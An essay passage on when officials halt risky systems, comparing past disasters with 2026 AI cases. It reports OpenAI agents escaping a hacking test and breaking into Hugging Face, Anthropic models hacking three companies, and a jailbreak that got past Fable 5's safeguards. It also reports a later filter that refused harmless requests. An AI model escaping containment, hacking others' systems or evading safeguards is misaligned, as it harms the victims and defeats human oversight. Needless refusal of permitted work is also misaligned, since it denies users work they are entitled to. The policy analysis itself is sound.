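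After that, the FAA did not rush to let the plane fly again. In September 2020 it said it was following "a thorough process, not a prescribed timeline", and it kept the MAX grounded until November. It also acted much faster when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in January 2024, grounding the affected planes the next day although nobody had died.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their deposits. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning. The government's deposit insurer initially estimated that the failure would cost its fund about $20 billion.

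The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, mainly through its regional bank in San Francisco. Supervisors there could have demanded faster repairs and restricted the bank's activities long before anybody needed to close it. The Fed's own review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published in April 2023, found that they had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In the summer of 2022, supervisors judged its management inadequate, which triggered limits on some kinds of growth. They also began drafting an agreement to force improvements, but had not finished it seven months later.

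Barr's review gives several reasons for this. The bank had grown so fast that it moved to a different supervisory team, which took time to get to know it. Supervisors worked by consensus and kept gathering evidence even when the weaknesses were plain. Staff also said they had felt pressure in earlier years to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticizing one. No written policy required this, but staff had picked up the expectation from meetings and their superiors' behavior.

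Public blame doesn't explain much about why supervisors didn't press Silicon Valley Bank harder in 2021, because most of what supervisors tell a bank is confidential and voters wouldn't have known either way. Industry influence is more plausible. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to exempt banks of its size from the strictest rules, and Congress loosened them in 2018. He also sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors until the day the bank failed, though directors have no say in supervision. This influence would have worked less directly than the senators' meetings over Lincoln Savings, through supervisors' belief that their bosses wanted less strict supervision.

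Barr had a reason to prefer this account, since it partly blamed the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, and Quarles rejected the account. But the Government Accountability Office, which doesn't answer to the Fed, also concluded that regulators had seen the problems and failed to escalate in time. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, kept her job.

American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell that low, because accounting rules let it leave out most of the losses on its bonds.

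### Why famous cases mislead

Armero, the 737 MAX and Silicon Valley Bank are famous because they ended badly. If regulators leave a bank alone and it recovers, nobody holds an inquiry into their decision. Looking only at disasters therefore makes officials seem more reckless than they are.

Suppose officials receive 1,000 warnings, each with a 2 percent chance of turning into a disaster, and a stop always costs a tenth as much as the disaster would. A stop is then worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent, so the officials are right to refuse every time. About 20 disasters will still happen. Investigators will find an ignored warning before each one, and someone who reads the 20 reports will wrongly conclude that officials should have listened.

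| | Disaster was coming | No disaster was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Official orders a stop** | Few people hear about it | People who paid for the stop remember it |
| **Official does nothing** | Inquiries, books and hearings | Nobody notices |

The 1989 eruption of Ruiz belongs in the top left of the table. Officials evacuated the area and nobody died, according to PreventionWeb's *A lesson in vulnerability*, and hardly anyone outside Colombia remembers it. The bottom right includes a dispute over a part of the 737 MAX's engine that twice filled planes with smoke in 2023. FAA staff disagreed about how serious the problem was, the planes kept flying, and the inspector general has since urged the agency to do more (AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*). The dispute will become famous if one of those planes crashes, but otherwise it will probably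 be forgotten, whether or not the FAA was right.

People who choose examples of excessive caution have the same selection problem. The vaccine pause and Japan's reactor shutdown are well known because the harm they caused was large or public, and a stop that caused little harm would attract little attention.

The bank studies largely avoid this problem. Brown and Dinç chose banks by size and ownership, so their data include weak banks that the government left open and that later recovered, as well as banks that collapsed. They also compare closures before and after elections, which have no obvious effect on how much danger a bank is in. This makes the studies better evidence that officials delay stops for political reasons than any single disaster is. But the studies can't show how many of the delays did serious harm, and bank regulators may behave differently from other officials.

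The individual cases are still useful for learning why officials hold back. The MAX engineers wrote their emails, and the committee in Ibagué kept its minutes, before anyone knew the outcome. Later interviews are less reliable because people who know about a disaster tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were.

### How a halt on frontier AI would differ

The most obvious difference is foreign competition. Grounding the MAX in the United States didn't make the plane more dangerous elsewhere, and other countries had already grounded it. An American official who halted a frontier model would probably be the first in the world to act, and if a foreign developer released a similar model a month later, the halt might prevent only part of the harm. If a halt has only an even chance of working, the probability of harm must be twice as high to justify it, so a threshold of 1 percent becomes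 2 percent. Officials may also exaggerate the risk that someone else will release a similar model, because it gives them a convenient reason to do nothing.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of danger. The MAX engineer could compare the estimated risk with the FAA's own limit and find that it was 13 times as high, and bank supervisors had capital ratios, though these were flawed. An official worried about an AI model may have test results that experts interpret differently, with no accepted threshold for when a model is too dangerous. That makes a halt harder to defend in public. It also makes it easier to defend not ordering one, because no investigator can later show that the risk exceeded an agreed limit.

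Officials dealing with frontier AI also have little history to learn from. INGEOMINAS could look up how often earthquakes had come before eruptions, and Armero stood on the mud of an 1845 flow that had killed about 1,000 people. Even so, officials there took the danger seriously only after the September explosion. The FAA acted after a second crash. Officials dealing with frontier AI may not get a smaller accident to learn from before a major one.

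Some of the harm from frontier AI may be impossible to reverse. The government could repay Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and Boeing could fix the remaining planes, but nobody could recall published model weights or undo a lasting loss of control. Waiting a few days for better data is sensible when the delay adds little risk, as was arguably the case with the MAX. It is much riskier when irreversible harm could occur during those days. A mistaken halt would be easier to undo, although the developer might not win back all the customers it lost.

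Frontier models also lose value faster than aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX was worth nearly as much to airlines after 20 months on the ground as before, and passengers flew on it again. A frontier model would be obsolete by then, so a long halt would destroy most of its commercial value, and the developer would resist every additional week.

Stopping a hosted model is logistically far easier than evacuating a town, because the developer can switch it off within hours. Much of what went wrong on Armero's last evening involved radios that didn't work, confused residents and the lack of a plan. An official who halts a model has fewer of those problems, and so fewer excuses for waiting.

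## What officials did about AI in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took only hours to get two of Anthropic's models switched off, although nobody had reported an attack using them. The government did not order a halt after OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into another company's systems.

### The warning from Amazon

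Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards to stop customers from using it for attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners because it is so good at hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

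*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

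Amazon may not have started this by itself. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

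The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

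### Ninety minutes

According to a source at Anthropic, officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The Commerce Department's letter barring foreign nationals from the models arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

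The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company could have avoided the order. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that officials then issued the order "reluctantly". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything. The official also said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, but the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

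They also disagree about the danger. Fox Business reported that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested eight other models, including one of its own older and weaker ones, on the one attack demonstration in Amazon's findings, and all eight could produce it.

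Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings when Anthropic shared them with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. The administration hasn't published evidence of anything worse. It may have had another reason to act. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the order. On the public evidence, the jailbreak alone looks like a poor reason to withdraw a model, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

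### What it cost

Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. They could still use its older models, including the ones behind Claude Code, its fast-growing programming product, so the disruption was smaller than if the whole company had been shut down. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users who found that the model now refused basic biology questions too.

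Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the damage to the company, comparing forecasts from before and after the order.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
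| Chance of selling shares by May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Company's value 90 days after the sale, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Company's value 90 days after the sale, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The middle estimate rose because investors had just valued SpaceX highly. The halt mainly lowered the low estimate, which regained roughly three-quarters of its loss, reaching about $720 billion, after Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest that a short halt on one company's best model did little lasting financial harm.

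Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Foreign customers also had reason to worry. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that if other people control your infrastructure, they can unplug it. If European governments respond by buying fewer American models, the order could cost other American developers more than it cost Anthropic.

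### Who criticized the officials

Nearly all the prominent critics attacked officials for acting, which fits the view that officials will order too few halts. Dozens of security executives signed a letter saying the supposed danger was a normal feature of any model that can write secure software. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said the usual remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and couldn't tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the government's letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

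Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that if telling the government about a model can lead to a halt, developers may tell it less. Officials would then have worse information when deciding about the next model, and could order more unneeded halts and miss more needed ones.

But the officials could share the blame with Anthropic, because Commerce had formally banned only foreign nationals. Sacks blamed the company for refusing a simple fix and said it was up to Anthropic to act next. Customers who believed him would have blamed Anthropic for at least part of their loss.

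In the threshold formula, this lowers a, the official's share of the blame for the cost of a halt. Amazon's call probably also raised b, the share of blame for a missed halt. If criminals had used the jailbreak a month later, investigators would have found that Amazon's chief executive had personally warned the treasury secretary. In the original example, a was 0.8 and b was 0.1, so the official's threshold was 6.7 percent. If a falls to 0.4 and b rises to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.8 percent, slightly below society's 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one phone call and a convenient choice of legal tool could make a reluctant official slightly too willing to order a halt.

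### What officials gained

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company didn't keep these commitments.

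Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this with the government. But after the halt, officials had more influence over the company than the voluntary review process required. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to licensing and that companies would now be afraid to cross the White House.

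Lutnick also claimed credit publicly. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A White House official later denied that the administration approves releases. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the order to argue that he had been right to stop doing business with Anthropic months earlier.

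The formula needs adjusting for this, because the only reward it includes for a halt is credit for averted harm. Nobody could show that the June order had averted any, but the officials got other, visible rewards in the company's commitments and an agreement they could announce. Such rewards lower the official's threshold, as a negative L (industry pressure in favor of a halt) would. Some of the commitments should also benefit the public. Earlier testing could reveal real dangers, and it gives officials a chance to act before customers depend on a model.

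The halt ended fairly quickly because officials accepted something Anthropic could deliver, a filter against one known technique. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had at first wanted safeguards nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. If officials had insisted on this, the models might still be offline. The quick end is some evidence against the fear that halts never end, but officials lifted the halt without learning whether Fable 5 had other weaknesses.

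### Asking OpenAI to wait

The administration soon restricted OpenAI too. The weekend after the order, GDN Online carried a report from The Information that a US official had indicated the administration was unlikely to force similar restrictions on other AI companies. But on June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first, and would approve access "customer by customer".

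*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. OpenAI agreed, although Altman said publicly that the process wasn't ideal. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was much easier to impose than the one on Fable 5. The public hadn't used GPT-5.6 yet, so nobody lost a tool they relied on, and officials didn't need to defend a formal order. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused a request. Administration officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before they ordered anything, according to Politico's account in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic may therefore have received an order,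 and OpenAI only a request, as much because of how each company responded as because of which one officials liked.

Criticism of the administration grew after the second restriction, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls for a predictable process with stable standards and warns that regulatory capture could leave only a few companies' models able to pass. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

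### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first reports described one rogue agent, but the independent evaluator METR found that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

On July 23, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House said it was monitoring the incident. President Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. Two weeks after the disclosure, officials had announced no order against OpenAI. But on August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers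 complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc".

People from both parties blamed the administration for doing too little. Steve Bannon and Senator Ron Wyden pointed to its closeness to the industry, and Bannon told Reuters that although he opposes big government, he wanted at least a basic system of regulation. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of being asleep at the wheel after taking millions from AI billionaires. Amy Kremer, a right-wing organizer who supports Trump, said the industry was building a moat around the White House. None of the four could prove that donations had affected the decision, but their complaints show that officials can be blamed for inaction once an AI incident has an identifiable victim.

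On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reports that the state claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

A lawsuit is politically much safer than a halt because it doesn't take a model away from anyone and leaves a judge to decide whether OpenAI did wrong. State officials also had a clear incident to point to and no need to stay on good terms with the company's allies in Washington. The suit may make developers more careful, since OpenAI could lose, but it came four months after the agents broke in.

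### How the two decisions compare

A halt after the July break-in could have taken two forms. Officials could have told OpenAI to stop testing agents this way until it had better safeguards, which would have disrupted customers very little. Or they could have made OpenAI withdraw its models from sale, which would have been at least as disruptive as the order against Anthropic.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's agents |
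|---|---|---|
| Visible cost of a halt | High, because customers were using Fable 5 | Low for stopping tests, high for withdrawing models |
| Visible harm | No reported attack | A break-in at a named company |
| Company's standing with the administration | Poor | Better |
| Complaints from other companies | Amazon and at least five others | No similar campaign reported |
| Tool at hand | Export controls, though of doubtful legality | No clear power over a company's own tests |
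| Decision | Halt | No halt |

Officials halted Fable 5 without an incident and did not halt OpenAI's tests after one. If they mainly feared blame for visible losses, they should have left Fable 5 alone and been readier to stop the tests. Their decisions also fit poorly with the experiments on blame, which suggested that officials would hold back before an incident and feel pressure to act after one. That pressure did appear, in the complaints from Bannon and the others, but officials apparently decided they could answer it with monitoring, talk of new controls and private discussions, which upset fewer people than a halt.

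The view that officials will halt too much explains their actions in June fairly well. They had a specific warning and would have looked terrible if they had ignored it before a serious attack. The same fear explains the request to OpenAI, since a company that had just complained about Fable 5 might well complain about the next powerful model. The view explains their actions in July less well, because by then the danger was real and OpenAI might have had another accident. Perhaps officials thought the worst was over because the break-in had already happened, whereas criminals could have used the jailbreak at any time.

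The evidence that industry pressure explains the halt is mixed. Officials halted Anthropic, which had quarreled with the administration and drawn complaints from other companies. They left alone a company whose president, with his wife, was a major donor to a committee supporting Trump. Amazon sells rival models through its cloud service, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy. But Amazon had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it too stood to lose from the halt. Jassy also told Bessent that every company's models worried him, which would be odd if he wanted to hurt a competitor.

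OpenAI's friends didn't spare it from the restriction on GPT-5.6 in June either. That summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems. This would have given an administration determined to punish Anthropic a much better excuse than a disputed jailbreak, but officials issued no second order. That makes a simple grudge a less likely explanation for the June order, though by then the two sides had made their deal and officials may have wanted to keep it. Sacks also denied that the quarrel over military uses had played any part in the June order.

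The available legal tools explain much of why officials issued an order to Anthropic in June but not to OpenAI in July. Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to people around the world, so officials could argue that export law applied. OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own test, and no American official has a clear power to stop such a test. This made a halt harder but did not rule one out. Lawyers' doubts about the June order show that officials were willing to stretch a law when they wanted to, and Commerce could have tried a similar letter in July. The letter would have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model, and the company might have had to suspend the tests.

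The June and July decisions differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The request to OpenAI and the lack of an order over Anthropic's break-ins help a little, mainly because they suggest that favoritism isn't the whole explanation. A halt on a company in good standing, against its wishes and without a complaint from a competitor, would be much better evidence that officials respond to danger. If officials didn't halt such a company after outside testers found a serious problem, the case for industry influence would be stronger.

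### Nobody has halted training

The government's decisions in 2026 concerned release, use and testing. No government appears to have stopped a frontier training run. One earlier halt on use came in 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. That order concerned privacy and affected one country, while the June 2026 order led to a worldwide shutdown.

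Officials have never halted the training of a model, although fear of public blame should deter them least at that stage, since customers can't miss a model they have never used. This suggests that other obstacles to halting training matter more, especially officials' weak legal powers and how little they can know about a model before its training is finished. Industry pressure could also help explain the lack of a halt, since the developer would fight one.

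### Anthropic delays its own model

Executives can halt training, and one company briefly did. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted the time to improve its security and its alignment work, which tries to make a model's goals match what its developers intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

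He also announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The delay went somewhat further than one observer had expected. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down by itself, based on the document the company filed before selling shares. In that document, Anthropic also described using AI to improve AI as central to its plans and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep any voluntary delay short.

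Amodei could order the delay more easily than an official could have. No customer lost access to a model, nobody could challenge his authority in court, and he could present the delay as responsible leadership. Anthropic had also priced its shares 12 days earlier, so the announcement couldn't reduce what it raised from the sale. The delay still put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, because OpenAI and Google had no obligation to wait.

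In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. Continued research at Anthropic and uninterrupted work elsewhere would make up for most of the lost time. Six weeks of better security could still be worthwhile if it stopped someone from stealing the model, since a thief wouldn't be bound by a later decision to halt it.

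## Rules that could change an official's incentives

No law can make averted harm visible, but Congress could change most of the other factors an official weighs. In the threshold formula, an official orders a halt when p > (aC + L)/((b + g)H), where a is the official's share of the blame for a halt, b is the official's share of the blame for a missed halt, g is the credit for averted harm and L is industry pressure. A rule makes missed halts less likely if it lowers a, C or L, raises b or g, or takes the decision away from the official.

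### Mandatory triggers for banks

In the 1980s American regulators let many insolvent savings and loans stay open, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act when a bank's capital (what it owns minus what it owes) falls below set levels. Regulators have less choice about what to do as capital falls further. Banks must meet several capital ratios, and the table uses total capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, except in the last row, which uses a simpler ratio.

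| Category | Current level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to raise capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | The regulator must also take a stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
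| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | The government takes over within 90 days, unless regulators document why something else would work better |

A trigger like this lowers a, because the official can say that the law required the order. It raises b, because ignoring a legal duty is hard to defend. It also gives courts a standard for reviewing a refusal, which they lacked in *Heckler v. Chaney*. A company that wants to avoid the order has to get the law changed or dispute the measurement.

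The early results were encouraging. In 2001, the economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks had raised their capital in response to the new rules without taking on more credit risk. In 2011, after the harder test of the financial crisis, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that regulators' use of the system had grown tenfold since 2008. But every bank that went through it because of low capital and then failed had still cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large a share of the banks' assets as the losses at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

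The main problem was that a bank's capital falls only after the danger has built up. A bank can report healthy capital until its loans go bad, although supervisors may have noticed years earlier that it was lending too much to property developers. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers. Most of the regulators and others it consulted still thought the system useful, because it pushed banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered the system in 2023 because of the same delay in capital measures.

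Officials can also keep their discretion by manipulating the measurement that a rule depends on. In May 2008 a federal regulator, Darrel Dochow, let the California lender IndyMac count $18 million from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept IndyMac in the top category. IndyMac failed that July, and an early estimate put the cost to the insurance fund at about $9 billion. Dochow had been a senior supervisor in Washington when the Lincoln Savings case moved there from San Francisco 20 years earlier.

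An AI trigger might require a 30-day suspension if independent testers found that a model could copy itself to outside computers without help. This trigger could lag behind the danger more than bank triggers do, because testers may discover a dangerous ability only after release, or never. It could also suspend a model whose safeguards made the ability harmless. Bank regulators can make an exception to the required takeover if they document their reasons, and an AI law could let officials do the same.

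### Officials who are hard to fire

Legislators can also insulate an official from political pressure with a fixed term, protection from dismissal and a budget that politicians can't easily cut. This mostly lowers L, since an official has less to fear from a president who can't fire them.

Central banks are the best-studied example. Politicians like low interest rates before an election, and the inflation comes later. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that a financial industry opposed to inflation might produce both the independent bank and the low inflation. In developing countries, turnover among central bank governors predicted inflation better than their legal protections did. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, fired the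 head of the central bank in March 2021, two days after the bank sharply raised interest rates.

Insulating an official from public blame helps only if the official also cares about doing the right thing. For an official who cares only about blame and credit, halving a, b and g together doesn't move the threshold, because it depends on their ratio. In the earlier example with a moderately conscientious official, the same halving lowers the threshold from 2.1 to 1.6 percent.

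The main objection to insulating officials is that they then don't answer to anybody. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should delegate to independent agencies only if they can set a clear goal and check whether the agency meets it. Inflation passes this test because statisticians publish it every month. Halts do badly on it because nobody can measure averted harm, so an insulated official could halt far too often or too rarely for years before anyone could prove it.

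American law might not allow much insulation anyway. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. In May 2025 it let President Trump keep two dismissed members of federal employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, and suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. Without such protection, a fixed term does little to prevent dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his.

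### A written record of refusals

An official who decides not to halt a model usually doesn't have to tell anyone. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would raise b, because after a disaster investigators would have a dated document showing what the official knew.

Under the 1991 banking law, when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, an inspector general must review how the regulator supervised the bank and why the loss happened. But this review comes only after the failure. Aviation has an earlier check. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Transportation Department a recommendation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing and must explain any refusal. The board can't force anyone to act. By its own count, recipients still adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though many of those adopted are presumably easy to accept.

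A duty to reply doesn't prevent delay. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the board urged the FAA to make the vapor in aircraft fuel tanks less flammable. The FAA didn't require this until 2008.

Having to give reasons could make officials more timid. In the drug experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants who expected to justify their decisions became more attached to the status quo. But a 1999 review by Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner found that accountability can improve people's thinking if they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinions they don't know. People who have to defend a choice they have already made mostly look for arguments in its favor. Officials should therefore write down their reasons when they decide, and reviewers should judge the decision by what the officials knew at the time.

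The duty also needs a specific trigger, since an official is in effect declining to halt each model on the market every day. A written warning from an outside tester would work. If the reasons are classified, a congressional committee could see them immediately and the public could see a redacted version later.

### Halts that expire

A halt that ends on a set date lowers C, and no official has to be brave enough to lift it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. It uses this power freely, and in May 2012 it suspended trading in the shares of 379 dormant companies in one day.

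Suppose that a 45-day halt on an AI model costs $10 billion instead of $100 billion, but has only an even chance of preventing the disaster because the danger may return afterwards. With the original shares of blame and credit, the official's threshold falls from 6.7 percent to about 1.3 percent. Society's threshold also falls, to 0.2 percent, so the official's is still almost seven times too high. If the company applies $40 billion of pressure even against a short halt, the official's threshold rises to 8 percent.

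Expiry dates fail when renewal becomes automatic. In the 1970s the SEC kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that it couldn't keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. National emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979 and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years. A law on AI halts should require new evidence for each renewal.

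### Private contact and industry jobs

Officials can resist lobbying more easily when other people can see it. The Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who privately lobbies its staff about most pending rules to file a public summary of the conversation. In formal hearings, federal law bans private contact about the merits of the case. Either approach lowers L, because a company that pressures an official risks embarrassment.

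A complete ban on private calls between companies and officials would be a mistake for AI, because officials need to hear safety warnings even from companies with mixed motives. Amazon's chief executive passed on one such warning in a private call. Publishing a log of calls would let officials listen while making it harder for them to give in quietly. But the log would miss the most important calls unless it covered the president, whom David Sacks phoned on the morning of the canceled signing.

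The prospect of a later job in industry can also put pressure on officials, though more slowly. In 2004, after a scandal in which an examiner had gone to work for Riggs, the bank he had supervised, Congress imposed a one-year ban on senior bank examiners taking jobs with banks they had recently overseen. Studies disagree about how much harm such moves do. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks were hiring them for their expertise in the rules rather than rewarding leniency.

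A long ban would also discourage engineers at AI companies from joining the government, which needs people who understand the models. A one-year ban on working for any company whose model the official had judged seems a reasonable compromise.

### Approval before release

If developers need an official's approval before they can proceed, each approval leaves a signed and dated record. The official then expects more blame for approving a system that causes harm, and less for halting one. The likely result is too many halts, as with the FDA's slow approvals of drugs.

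Requiring tests before release may also fail to hold a model back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. CAISI couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An overworked agency would therefore let models through by default, as the FDA could with drugs before 1962.

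What happens if an official hasn't decided by the deadline matters more than whether the rule is called "approval". Letting the release go ahead gives a timid official an easy way to avoid blame for a delay, but blocking it until the official decides could keep the developer waiting indefinitely. One compromise is to block it only when an outside tester has reported a serious danger. Open-weight models deserve a stricter rule, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

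### Two bills with stop orders

Four proposals in Congress would give officials new powers over frontier models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) came out the same week, and its sponsors have since revised it. The table compares the July texts.

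| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Finding needed | An incident has already occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Main targets | Models in use | Development, release and internal use |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |
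| Company's appeal | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, review by a federal appeals court | Hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then federal court |
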